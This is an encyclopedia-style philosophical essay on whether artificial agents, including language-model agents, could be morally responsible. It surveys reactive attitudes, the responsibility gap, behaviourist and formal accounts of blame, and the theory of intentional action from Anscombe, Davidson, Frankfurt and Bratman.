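# Whether Artificial Agents Could Be Morally Responsible for What They Do

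## What it means to hold an agent responsible for an action

An agent is morally responsible for an action when it is fitting to praise or blame the agent for it. Philosophers have mostly studied moral responsibility in adult humans, though since at least the 1980s some have asked whether a computer could have it too. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte 2024) illustrates the idea with two people who step on your foot: Abegail because somebody pushed her, and Babila because she wants to hurt you. Your foot hurts just as much either way, but you would probably call Babila cruel and disapprove of what she did. You would not judge Abegail this way once you learned that she was pushed.

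An older version of the case appears in P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the starting point for most later work on the subject. Someone treads on your hand, either by accident while trying to help you or out of contempt or malice. Strawson wrote that the pain "may be no less acute" in the first case, but that you would feel a certain kind of resentment only in the second (quoted in Pamela Hieronymi, *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*).

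The overt behaviour in these cases is whatever an observer can describe without mentioning anyone's inner states. An action is behaviour that an agent performs, as opposed to something that merely happens to it or in it. Abegail's foot came down, but she did not bring it down, just as a patient does not kick the doctor when a tap on the knee makes the leg jump. An action need not follow any deliberation. *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI* (Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller 2021) gives the example of someone who dodges a flying frisbee without stopping to think. An action does not need a body either. If a language model performs actions at all, they consist in producing text, some of which other software then carries out as commands.

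Unlike Abegail, Strawson's clumsy helper did perform an action, and the crushed hand was an unwanted effect of it. So a person can hurt someone's foot or hand without it reflecting badly on them, either because they performed no action or because they acted without ill will.

Abegail remains causally responsible for the sore foot, just as a loose roof tile can be responsible for a dented car. Someone is legally responsible if a legal system will punish them or make them pay. Legal responsibility often goes with moral fault, but not always. A manufacturer may owe damages for a defective product even if nobody there was careless, and a friend who forgot your birthday out of indifference is at fault, though no court will hear your complaint.

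### Praise, blame and the reactive attitudes

Strawson approached responsibility through the reactive attitudes, the feelings people have when they hold one another responsible. People feel resentment when they are injured by someone's ill will or disregard, gratitude when someone is intentionally kind to them, and guilt when they do wrong themselves. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller add pride and admiration to the attitudes involved in praise, and add indignation, which a bystander can feel on another's behalf, to those involved in blame. All these attitudes rest on a demand that people show each other some degree of regard.

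Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller also distinguish these responses from mere attempts to influence someone. The responses address what the agent has already done, even if they happen to improve its conduct later. They represent the agent as deserving them. Their real object is what philosophers call quality of will, the good will, ill will or indifference towards others that an act expresses.

A response can therefore be useful without being fitting. Publicly denouncing an innocent man might deter crime, and shouting at a jammed printer may make the shouter feel better, but neither target merits the treatment. Altehenger and colleagues compare unfitting blame to amusement at a joke that is not funny. Someone could have a good reason to laugh anyway, for example because their boss told the joke, but that reason would not make it funny.

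People sometimes suspend the reactive attitudes. According to an Open University course on Strawson's essay, he thought it appropriate to take an "objective attitude" towards people who are not fully responsible because of who or how they are, such as a child or an addict. This attitude leaves out some of the usual reactive feelings and so rules out some kinds of dealings with the person. One manages, treats or tries to teach such a person where one might have quarrelled with somebody else. Engineers routinely take something like this attitude to faulty software when they look for the cause and fix it. An artificial agent is a made system, such as a robot or a language model with software tools, that pursues goals by acting on its surroundings. Whether anything more than the objective attitude could ever be fitting towards such an agent depends on what produces its behaviour.

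### Three senses of responsibility

"Responsible" has more than one moral sense, and a being might be responsible in one sense but not another. Gary Watson distinguished two of them in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996), and David Shoemaker distinguished three in *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015).

An agent is responsible for an act in the attributability sense when the act reveals something good or bad about the agent. In an example that Altehenger and colleagues adapt from Miranda Fricker, two people discuss a coming strike in France. One puts it down to the lorry drivers' greed, while the other faults a stingy management. Each speaker forms a poor moral opinion of someone because of what they did, and can do so without being angry or wanting anyone punished.

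An agent is responsible in the sense of answerability if others can ask it to give and defend its reasons. A head teacher who cancels a school trip owes the parents an explanation, even if the decision was good.

Accountability is the sense of responsibility in which others may justifiably resent, sanction or thank an agent for what it did. If a neighbour borrows your car, dents it and lies about the dent, you can justifiably be angry and demand repayment. If the same neighbour sits up all night with your sick father, gratitude is appropriate.

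Philosophers disagree about whether these senses of responsibility are really distinct. Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert hold that attributability is the only kind of responsibility, so anyone blameworthy in that sense is blameworthy in every sense that matters. Altehenger and colleagues assume, with Watson and Shoemaker, that it is one kind among several. The disagreement matters for machines. If a system's conduct really did express indifference to the people around it, it would be blameworthy without qualification on Smith and Talbert's view. If the senses are distinct, the system might deserve a low opinion but no resentment.

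The disagreement also affects how to read the literature. Altehenger and colleagues argue that some artificial systems can be blameworthy, but only in the sense of attributability. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller leave the matter open, and they require more of a responsible agent. It must be accountable or answerable, and it must deserve praise and blame in a sense that on many accounts extends to sanctions and rewards. One could therefore accept Altehenger and colleagues' conclusion and still share Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller's doubts.

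### Conditions on being a moral agent

The standard account has two conditions, one of which is control: the act must have been suitably up to the agent. Abegail's stumble was not up to her in this way. Many philosophers explain this kind of control as reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons for and against an act and to adjust one's conduct to them.

The epistemic condition requires that the agent was, or could easily have been, aware of what it was doing and why that mattered morally. Someone who treads on your foot in a dark cinema, with no way of knowing it is there, controls the step but fails this condition. Some philosophers add that the awareness must be first-person, meaning that the agent is aware of the act as its own.

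On this reading, neither condition requires a will that escapes the laws of nature. A being could respond to reasons even in a world where earlier events determine everything that happens. Philosophers who think responsibility is possible in such a world are called compatibilists. Their view is contested for human beings, but it is almost unavoidable for machines, since Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller know of nobody who has suggested that an artificial system might have a will that escapes those laws.

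A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Philosophers call a being that others can wrong a moral patient, and many moral patients are not moral agents. Tormenting a newborn baby or a dog wrongs it, for example, but neither can wrong anyone. Whether an AI system could be a moral patient is a separate question, and answering it would not settle whether the system could be to blame for anything.

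Most philosophers agree that current computers are not moral agents in the sense that implies responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023). Designing computers to work out the right thing to do, which researchers call machine ethics, is different from making them morally responsible, because a system might reliably make the right choice and still deserve no credit for it.

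### How a language-model agent comes to act

Most of the systems that now make the question pressing are newer than that 2023 verdict. Each is built around a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set in stages.

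The first stage is pretraining, in which a training program runs the model over an enormous amount of text and repeatedly makes slight adjustments to the weights to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. After pretraining, the model is good at continuing text. Given the first half of a recipe, it will output a plausible second half, but it does not reliably follow instructions.

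Reinforcement learning comes later. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or software that checks the answer. Developers choose the tasks and the scoring, but nobody writes down the steps the model should follow. Training tends to preserve whatever internal processing produces high scores.

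Developers turn the model into an agent by adding a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and manages the exchange between them. Suppose a user asks for a bug in some accounting software to be fixed. The scaffold passes the request to the model along with a list of available tools. The model outputs text that works through the problem, which developers call reasoning, and then a command to open a file. The scaffold runs the command and adds the file's contents to the text. The model uses this longer text to produce more reasoning and another command, perhaps to run the software's tests. Later commands might change a line and run the tests again. The loop continues until the model outputs a message that the job is finished or reaches a limit on time or text. The model's weights normally stay fixed throughout, so the growing written record is the main link between earlier and later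 steps. Developers' use of the word "reasoning" does not settle whether the model reasons in the sense that bears on responsibility.

These runs can now accomplish a great deal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by their time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is expected to succeed about half the time. The agents themselves usually work several times faster than the experts. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

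OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an account of the company's own research published the same month, offers a second measure, based on everyday work. It estimates that by October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Such work is usually messier than the self-contained, well-specified tasks in METR's tests, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Agents also lag in judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

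An agent with a long time horizon can take many steps that no person chose or even looked at. A long time horizon does not prove intention, let alone blameworthiness.

### The responsibility gap

You would hold a human broker responsible for losing your savings, but if a trading program lost them, you would be more likely to blame the programmer. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller use this contrast to introduce the problem that the programmer of a system that learns may not know what rules it is following. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the less people can control or intervene in a machine's behaviour, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it, and that a "responsibility gap" is opening as a result. Robert Sparrow raised a similar worry about autonomous weapons in 2007, focusing mainly on punishment. The argument for a gap needs two premises: that neither the designers nor the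 users had the control or knowledge that responsibility requires, and that the machine cannot be responsible either. If both hold, serious harm may occur for which nobody is to blame. The Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, posed a different problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people had contributed through software errors, poor testing and inadequate investigation, and the difficulty was dividing the blame among them. The first premise can be challenged, since people who release a system they cannot predict may be at fault for doing so. A theory of artificial moral agency could overturn the second, though how far this would close the gap depends on the sense of responsibility at stake. Altehenger and colleagues grant that if the gap concerns whom to punish, or who is obliged to explain, then showing that a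 machine is blameworthy in the attributability sense does nothing to close it.

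## Whether right or wrong outward behaviour is enough

If behaviour alone could make a machine a moral agent, people could hold it to moral standards without first settling what goes on inside it. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) made an influential case for such a view, a "mind-less morality" in which something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. Later writers went further and argued that the right behaviour could also make a machine responsible.

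### Agency at a level of abstraction

The argument begins with the different ways people describe the same thing. An owner might describe a car by how many owners it has had, a mechanic by the state of its engine, and an insurer by the price of its spare parts. Each uses a different set of observables, meaning features that can take definite values. Floridi and Sanders call such a set a level of abstraction and hold that whether something is an agent depends on the level at which one describes it.

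At a very coarse level, anything that produces an effect is an agent, so a human being and an earthquake fall into the same class. To separate them, Floridi and Sanders add three conditions. An agent must be interactive, so that it and its surroundings act on each other. It must be autonomous, able to change its own state without anything outside it prompting the change. It must also be adaptable, which means that its interactions can alter the rules by which it changes state, so that to an observer it seems to learn.

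They illustrate this with Menace, a matchbox machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961. It has a matchbox for each of about 300 positions, and each box holds coloured beads that stand for the legal moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. When the game ends, the operator removes the beads drawn during it if Menace lost, doubles them if it drew, and quadruples them if it won. Over many games, Menace stops losing.

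Someone watching a single game sees no learning, but over a whole tournament they would see Menace change how it chooses moves. At that level, Menace is adaptable and therefore an agent. A person who can look into the boxes and read the rules finds one fixed procedure for moving beads, so at that level Menace is not adaptable and therefore not an agent. Floridi and Sanders think the tournament view suits most modern software, because users normally cannot inspect the code.

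Floridi and Sanders define a moral agent as any agent whose actions can cause moral good or evil. They describe two hospital carers, one human and one machine, seen through a security camera. Both respond to the patient's condition, make decisions without prompting and revise their methods in the light of earlier treatments. One kills the patient and the other cures her. Floridi and Sanders argue that an observer who cannot tell which carer is the machine should count both as moral agents. The observer could then set a threshold on what is observed, such as a maximum dose of a drug, and call an agent good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it.

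They do not conclude that the machine is responsible. They compare it to Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were. In their view, he was the source of an evil but was not responsible for it. They call such machines "accountable", but mean only that the good or evil has its source in the machine. This is much weaker than the kind of accountability that makes resentment or thanks appropriate.

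The view is therefore far from the usual concept of a moral agent, which, according to Brey (2014), tends to include an ability to reason about right and wrong. The machine carer might not reason in this way. It is also odd that something could stop being an agent when somebody lifts the lid of a matchbox. This may not matter if "agent" is only a convenient label, but hiding a machine's code could not make it blameworthy.

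### Other minds and everyday blame

A common objection to the machine carer is that it has no inner life. Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, answers that requiring an inner life runs into the problem of other minds, the puzzle of how anyone can know that other people have minds. You can only infer another person's pain from signs such as a wince or a complaint. If people treat each other as moral agents without observing one another's inner states, it seems unfair to demand more of a machine. Tollon therefore proposes defining moral agency by the functions a system performs. He concludes that a machine might one day be responsible for something no human is responsible for, whether or not anyone could punish it.

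Inner states may still matter even though people cannot check them directly. Jurors distinguish murder from accident by inferring intention from what the defendant did, said and stood to gain. Tollon's argument is strongest against a requirement of felt experience, since two people could agree about everything a machine does and how it works and still disagree about whether it feels anything. It is weaker against a requirement such as having a goal, because a goal affects how a system works. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, asks only that some test for each condition be possible, and accepts that nobody may have devised a good one yet.

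Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, starts instead from the everyday practice of holding people responsible and asks which abilities it requires. Suppose a friend promised to help you move house but stayed in a sports bar to watch the end of a match. As an adult, he already knew that promises matter, so your resentment does not teach him a moral reason he had missed. But he finds it unpleasant, and he may keep his next promise to avoid it. Gogoshin argues that blame and praise directly influence only behaviour, much as conditioning does. They require people to be sensitive to approval and disapproval, and they cultivate reliable rule-following, whatever the reasons behind it. On this view, a robot that reliably followed the moral rules of its surroundings would meet the same standard and so would also be morally responsible. Gogoshin warns that a higher standard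 would probably exclude many human beings from the moral community.

The example of the broken promise also counts against this conclusion. In Gogoshin's version, you resent your friend when you learn his motive. If you had learned instead that he spent the afternoon in hospital with an injured child, he would have broken the same promise, but you would have had nothing to resent. People often accept excuses like this, so they are trying to judge what lies behind behaviour, even if they may judge it poorly. Gogoshin also grants that deserving praise or blame takes more, such as knowledge and control. So a robot could be responsible in Gogoshin's sense and still deserve neither.

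Gogoshin reports that Mark Coeckelbergh has argued that since people ascribe responsibility to each other based on appearances, they should do the same with robots. Semler gives a case that suggests otherwise, in which someone begins to form a relationship with a voice on the telephone, then learns that it is an automated response and stops regarding it as having moral status. The caller had relied on appearances, as everyone must, but only as evidence of what was speaking.

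### The same behaviour from different sources

These replies belong to a general argument against treating behaviour as enough:

1. Blame responds to what an agent's behaviour reveals about the agent, such as malice, indifference or carelessness.
2. The same overt behaviour can have different sources, and only some of them involve anything of that kind.
3. So two agents can behave in the same way even though blame fits only one of them.
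4. Behaviour is therefore evidence that an agent is responsible, but it does not make the agent responsible.

Ordinary examples do not fully establish the second premise. Semler describes a toddler who shares his toys only so that he can play with others. He may look just like a child who thinks sharing is right, but he would refuse to share if that got him more playtime. A behaviourist, here meaning someone who thinks behaviour settles the matter, can agree that the two children differ, because they would behave differently in other circumstances. To test the premise properly, we need two agents that would behave alike in all circumstances.

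Suppose a hospital has two systems for deciding who gets its last free bed, and staff exchange written messages with both. The first, the Deliberator, represents each patient's needs and prospects, compares them and chooses. The second, the Table, stores a reply for every possible exchange of messages up to a certain length, then looks up the current exchange and copies out the reply. The two systems always give identical replies, including to follow-up questions. One night both give the bed to a donor's nephew with a sprained wrist and turn away a seriously ill woman. When a nurse objects, both reply that donors come first. Ned Block used a machine similar to the Table in 1981 to argue that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour.

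The Deliberator considered the woman's illness and gave it less weight than the donation. That may fall short of blameworthy indifference, but it is at least something in the system that blame could be about. The Table never compared the two patients. If its reply expresses callousness, the callousness belongs to someone else, such as an administrator who wrote the entries. If an engineer filled the Table by running the Deliberator on every possible exchange, the weighing happened earlier, in the Deliberator. If the entries came about by an enormous coincidence, nobody weighed anything. The Table would produce the same words in each case. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, supports a similar verdict on agents that run on a fixed table. From the designer's point of view, such a system is not a moral agent, and the designer is entirely responsible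 for whatever it does.

Floridi and Sanders's condition of adaptability does not distinguish the two systems. Since the Table's entries depend on the whole exchange so far, it would appear to a user to learn from the conversation. Someone who could see all the workings would count neither system as adaptable, because the Deliberator also follows a fixed procedure. The two systems differ at a level of abstraction that includes whether anything in the system represents the woman's need and affects the choice. Floridi and Sanders's method allows that level, and it seems the right one for questions about blame.

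A behaviourist could reply that the Table is impossible. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 words, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Any real system that handles endless new cases as a deliberator would must use a more efficient method than looking up answers, and it is probably keeping track of the relevant considerations. On this view, sufficiently varied behaviour settles the question in practice, and we should give little weight to intuitions about an impossible machine.

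This is a good point about evidence, and it gives us reason to test artificial agents on many unfamiliar cases and to take consistent results seriously. But it does not show that behaviourism is right, because it treats varied behaviour as evidence of the processing behind it. It also rules out only the most extreme impostor. A system might do well on many kinds of cases by picking up superficial patterns, such as which words usually go with approval. Language models are trained on vast amounts of text in which people justify themselves and apologise, so a well-phrased apology from one is weaker evidence of regret than the same apology from a person.

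None of this means the processing has to be biological. Semler imagines an extraterrestrial, TJ, who seems to meet every condition for moral agency, and considers whether it would matter if TJ's brain turned out to be made of gummy worms. On Semler's functionalist approach, moral agency depends on capacities that different materials could provide.

### Formal definitions of blame and responsibility

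Some computer scientists take a middle position. They judge an agent by what it expected to happen and what else it could have done, as well as by its outputs, but they do not require it to have feelings or free will.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes a situation with a causal model, a set of variables linked by equations. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one other person. A is 1 if the agent pulls the lever and 0 if not, O₁ is 1 if the five die, and O₂ is 1 if the one dies. The equations are O₁ = 1 − A and O₂ = A. Because an agent may be unsure of the equations or the circumstances, the model also includes a probability for each possibility. A utility function gives every complete outcome a number for how much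 the agent prefers it.

Suppose the agent performs action a, and φ is a bad outcome. For any alternative action a′, they define:

δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′))

Here Pr(φ if a) is the probability, judged before the agent acts, that φ will happen if the agent does a. So δ measures how much more likely φ is with a than with a′, and it is zero if φ is no more likely with a. The degree of blameworthiness of a for φ, relative to a′, is:

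db(a, a′, φ) = δ(a, a′, φ) × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

The terms c(a) and c(a′) are the expected costs of the two actions, such as effort, danger or distress, in units of utility. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less the costs matter. The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness for φ is the highest value of db across all the alternatives.

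In one of their examples, six people will die if the agent leaves a lever alone. If the agent pulls it, five of them will still die, and the sixth will die with probability 0.2. If the agent leaves it alone, δ for the sixth death is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so when the two options cost the same, the agent is blameworthy for that death to degree 0.8. For each of the other five deaths, δ is 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent is not blameworthy. Suppose we add to their example that pulling the lever would burn the agent's hand, at a cost of 3 units, while doing nothing costs 0. If N is 10, the cost multiplies the blame for the sixth death by (10 − 3)/10 = 0.7, which lowers it to 0.56. If N is 100, the degree is 0.776. Whoever applies the formula chooses N, and so decides how far a burnt hand excuses the agent.

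Whoever applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula for blameworthiness must also choose the probabilities. Using the agent's own could excuse negligence, because a drunk driver may sincerely believe that an accident is unlikely, and a doctor who never read the warnings may believe that a drug is safe. For the doctor, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using the probabilities the doctor would have had after reading the warnings. This lets the formula cover negligence, but someone must first decide what the agent ought to have known. The formula also leaves out intention, which they define separately, so an agent who diverts a trolley to save five people counts as fully blameworthy for the one death.

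Harms that would have happened anyway cause a further problem. Suppose each member of a ten-person firing squad is certain that the others will shoot. No single shot changes the probability that the victim will die, so δ is zero for all ten and nobody is to blame. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, finds this kind of result unacceptable and proposes two conditions for being responsible for an outcome:

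- **Causal condition:** the agent's action caused the outcome.
- **Epistemic condition:** the agent believed that some alternative would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left it equally likely while making it less likely that the agent's own action caused it.

Beckers holds that something is a cause, roughly, if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome, or if a chain of such causes links it to the outcome. There must also be an alternative action that would not have produced the outcome by the same route. If two assassins' bullets pierce the victim's heart at the same moment, both assassins caused the death, though neither could have prevented it. If one bullet hits first and the victim collapses out of the other's path, only the first assassin caused the death, though Beckers thinks the second assassin's act is still blameworthy.

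The second part of the epistemic condition deals with the firing squad. A shooter who held fire would not have saved the victim, but would have avoided being one of the killers. The likelihood of the outcome still takes priority over the likelihood of causing it. In another of Beckers's cases, an assassin thinks there is a 0.6 probability that a colleague will set off a bomb. The assassin flips a second switch, which makes the explosion certain. Because of the wiring, flipping the switch has a 0.4 probability of causing the explosion, while leaving it alone has a 0.6 probability of causing it. Flipping the switch makes the assassin less likely to be the cause, but he is responsible because he knowingly made the explosion more likely.

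These definitions capture distinctions that a description of outward behaviour misses, such as the difference between a delivery robot that had no way of detecting a child behind a hedge and one that detected the child and drove on. But both definitions take the agent's beliefs as given. Anyone could write down probabilities and utilities that fit the Table's replies, and the Table would then get the same score as the Deliberator. Beckers also assumes that an AI system controls any action that results from the correct operation of its program, a condition the Table easily meets.

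The definitions also don't require the agent to understand that an outcome matters morally. A program could assign a high probability to someone's death without treating the death as a reason against any action, and the same formulas would apply if the outcome were the loss of a chess piece. Beckers accepts that responsibility in this sense is weaker than blame or praise, which would require an account of harm and benefit and possibly of intention. The formulas are therefore more useful for judging how much blame an agent deserves than for deciding whether it can deserve any.

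### Acting wrongly without being responsible

Semler agrees with Floridi and Sanders that an agent can do wrong without being responsible for it, but requires more of an agent before its actions can count as wrong. Semler calls an agent whose actions can be morally right or wrong a deontic moral agent. Such an agent must be capable of intentional action, which on Semler's account involves mental states such as beliefs and desires, and it must have moral concepts. A patch of ice that makes a pedestrian slip does not act, while a lion that kills a gazelle acts but does nothing wrong, because it has no concept of wrongness.

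A responsible moral agent can also be to blame for its actions, in the accountability sense. For this, Semler adds that the agent must be able to respond to moral reasons and understand why an action matters morally. Lennie, in the novel *Of Mice and Men*, has a serious cognitive impairment and kills animals, and eventually a person, without meaning to. He knows to some extent that he has done wrong, but Semler does not consider him responsible. Many children are in a similar position.

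Others tie moral agency more closely to responsibility. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* treats the properties that make something accountable for its behaviour as the ones that make it a moral agent. On this view, adults who call a child's punch "wrong" might only be teaching the child. Semler replies that people also call the punch wrong when the child is not there to learn from it, and say the same of harm done by psychopaths they do not expect to improve. Semler also describes a man who is coerced into stealing a colleague's dog, and who does wrong without being responsible. This case is less persuasive because the man is normally a responsible agent and only has an excuse. Lennie and the children are better evidence for a distinct kind of agent that can do wrong without being responsible.

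The distinction also makes the idea of a responsibility gap more precise. If a bank manager puts a giraffe in charge of security and it walks off with the money, the manager has done something wrong but the giraffe has not, so there is no wrong act by the giraffe for anyone to answer for. Suppose instead that a deontic agent that is not a responsible agent distributes welfare benefits unfairly. It has acted wrongly but is not to blame. Whoever gave it the job may be to blame for that choice, but Semler thinks nobody is responsible for the unfair distribution itself. An AI system could create such a gap only if it could act intentionally, and Semler argued in 2025 that existing systems could not, because they lacked mental states.

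## The parts of an intentional action and the excuses that match them

On Semler's account, whether an AI system could act wrongly depends on whether it could act intentionally. The modern debate about what acting intentionally involves grew out of Anscombe's (1957) book on human action, *Intention*, which defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies when used to ask for someone's reason for acting.

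### One action under many descriptions

Suppose you ask a woman why she is opening a window. If she says she wants to let the smoke out, she gives a reason. If she says "for no particular reason", she still accepts the question. But if she says she didn't know she was doing it, she rejects the question, and her action is not intentional. People can also name a cause of what they did without giving a reason for it, as when someone says they knocked a cup off the table because they were startled.

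A person can know what they are doing under one description but not under another. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* describes her example of a man who knows that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank is Smith's. He performs one action, which is intentional under the description "sawing a plank" but not under "sawing Smith's plank". Similarly, the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Oedipus could intentionally strike a man and unintentionally strike his own father with the same blow.

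In Anscombe's best-known example, a man working a pump is asked why he is moving his arm up and down, and he says he is pumping water. He is pumping water to refill the supply of a nearby house, and he is refilling the supply to poison the people who live there. These are four true descriptions of one action, and each after the first gives the intention behind the action as the previous one describes it.

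Anscombe then changed the case so that the man knows the water is poisoned but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. If he is telling the truth, he poisons the household knowingly but not intentionally. Even so, he can be to blame for more than he intends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, she held that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder, as when an air force bombs civilians to make their government surrender. Doing something else that you know will kill an innocent person may or may not be murder, depending on the details. For example, a doctor who gives a dying patient a drug for terrible pain, knowing that it will also shorten the patient's life, might not be a murderer.

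### Reasons as causes

Anscombe's question picks out intentional actions, but it leaves open how a reason is connected to the action it explains. Donald Davidson proposed an answer in a 1963 paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Someone who acts for a reason has what he called a pro attitude, such as a desire or a sense of duty, towards actions of a certain kind, and believes that this action is of that kind. A man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. In doing so, he unknowingly alerts a prowler. Flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are the same action, but his reason explains it only when it is described as flipping the switch.

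The desire and belief rationalise the action, which means that they show what the agent saw in it, and they also cause it. Davidson argued that rationalising is not enough without causation, because someone can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. A woman may want to lose weight and believe that cycling would help, yet cycle to work only because her car has broken down. Davidson also imagined someone who poisons Charles, and who wants both to spare him pain and to have him out of the way. The poisoner could be wrong about which motive led to the act. We would blame the poisoner differently depending on which motive caused it.

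Many philosophers at the time denied that reasons could be causes. They argued, among other things, that causes fall under general laws, while nobody knows a law by which a given desire always leads to a given action. Davidson replied that a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* may cause a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. No law connects events reported on those pages, or even hurricanes and catastrophes, but a law stated in the terms of physics may cover the same two events. Similarly, a desire could cause an action even if the relevant law mentions only neurons.

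Davidson later used the idea of descriptions to say which events in a person's life are actions. A person performs an action when what they do is intentional under at least one description. If you spill your coffee on purpose, that is an action. If you empty your cup on purpose, thinking it contains tea, spilling the coffee is still your action, though you didn't do it intentionally. If somebody jogs your hand and the coffee spills, the spilling is not your action. A naval officer who sinks the *Bismarck*, believing it is the *Tirpitz*, has made a mistake, but sinking the *Bismarck* is still his action.

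### When the causes work in the wrong way

In a 1973 paper, Davidson described a problem for his own theory. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the other man falls. The climber's desire and belief gave him a reason to let go, and they caused his hand to open, but he didn't let go intentionally.

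Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The deviation can also occur outside the agent. In a case that Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses widely, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. We could rule out this case by requiring events to unfold roughly as the killer planned. That would not obviously rule out the climber's case, since things go wrong before he has begun to carry out a plan. Requiring that he also want to loosen his grip would not help, because that desire might unnerve him too. Davidson concluded that reasons must cause an action in the right way, and he despaired of spelling out what the right way was. Finding that a machine's goal and its belief about how to achieve it caused an output would therefore not be enough to show that the output was an intentional action.

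Harry Frankfurt's 1978 paper "The Problem of Action" set out to explain the contrast between "what an agent does and what merely happens to him" (quoted in the lecture notes *Mind and Reality*). His answer was that agents guide their movements while they make them. Guidance need not involve constant effort. A driver whose car is coasting downhill at the right speed may do nothing, but is still guiding the car by being ready to brake or steer if it goes wrong. The climber does not guide his fingers in this way, because they open when his nerve fails and he is in no position to slow or correct them.

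Frankfurt's account also covers simpler creatures. A spider walking across a table directly controls the movements of its legs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, whereas a person having a seizure does not control their movements. If spiders have no intentions, the spider's walking is active behaviour that is not intentional under any description, contrary to Davidson's test. *Mind and Reality* questions whether we can be sure that spiders have no intentions, and points to research on their cognition. Frankfurt's account also needs a way to tell guidance by an agent from regulation by one of its parts. For example, your pupils widen and narrow to suit the light, but a mechanism in your body controls them and you do not.

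### Intentions as parts of plans

Davidson's early theory barely covered intentions for the future. You can intend to visit your sister in June without doing anything about it yet. Some philosophers tried to reduce such an intention to desires and beliefs. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, argued that this overlooks what intentions are for. People are planning creatures who settle matters in advance so that they can coordinate what they do later with their other activities and with other people.

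Deciding what to do can give an agent an intention, which her desires and beliefs alone do not supply. A traveller may find two trains equally attractive and pick the earlier one. She can then book a taxi to meet it and tell her sister when to expect her. Her desires need not have changed, but she now intends to take the earlier train, and that intention shapes her further decisions.

Intentions also have to fit together in a way that desires do not. Bratman could reasonably want to play basketball and to finish his paper today while knowing that he couldn't do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend to do both. A Lund University summary (2016) of his later work adds a norm of means-end coherence. People often want something without wanting to do what it takes to get it, but someone who intends to get it is under pressure to settle on a means.

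In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman treated intentions as elements of partial plans. Plans are partial because people fill in the details as they go. Someone who intends to fly home on Sunday evening must still work out how to reach the airport, and if they have arranged to meet a friend that afternoon, they can rule out the afternoon bus. Plans are also fairly stable. Travelers don't normally reconsider flying home every time they pass a hotel, but they would if a storm closed the airport. On this view, an intention is a state that commits an agent to a course of action and guides its planning and conduct until the agent completes or abandons it. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) used the same ideas in a design for artificial agents.

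Bratman argued that someone can do something intentionally without intending to do exactly that. In his example, he plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. The games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets, and he knows this, but each is so difficult that trying both improves his chance of hitting one. Suppose he skilfully hits the left-hand target. He surely does so intentionally. If this required an intention to hit that target, he must also have intended to hit the other one, since he was trying just as hard to hit it. He would then have had two intentions that he knew he could not fulfil together, which would be irrational. But his strategy was sensible. Bratman concluded that he needed to intend something, but not specifically to hit the target he hit.

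This conclusion bears on foreseen side effects, which Jeremy Bentham called "obliquely" intentional. People often say that someone who knowingly causes harm does so intentionally. Bratman thought our interest in responsibility could properly influence which actions we call intentional without changing our account of what the agent intended.

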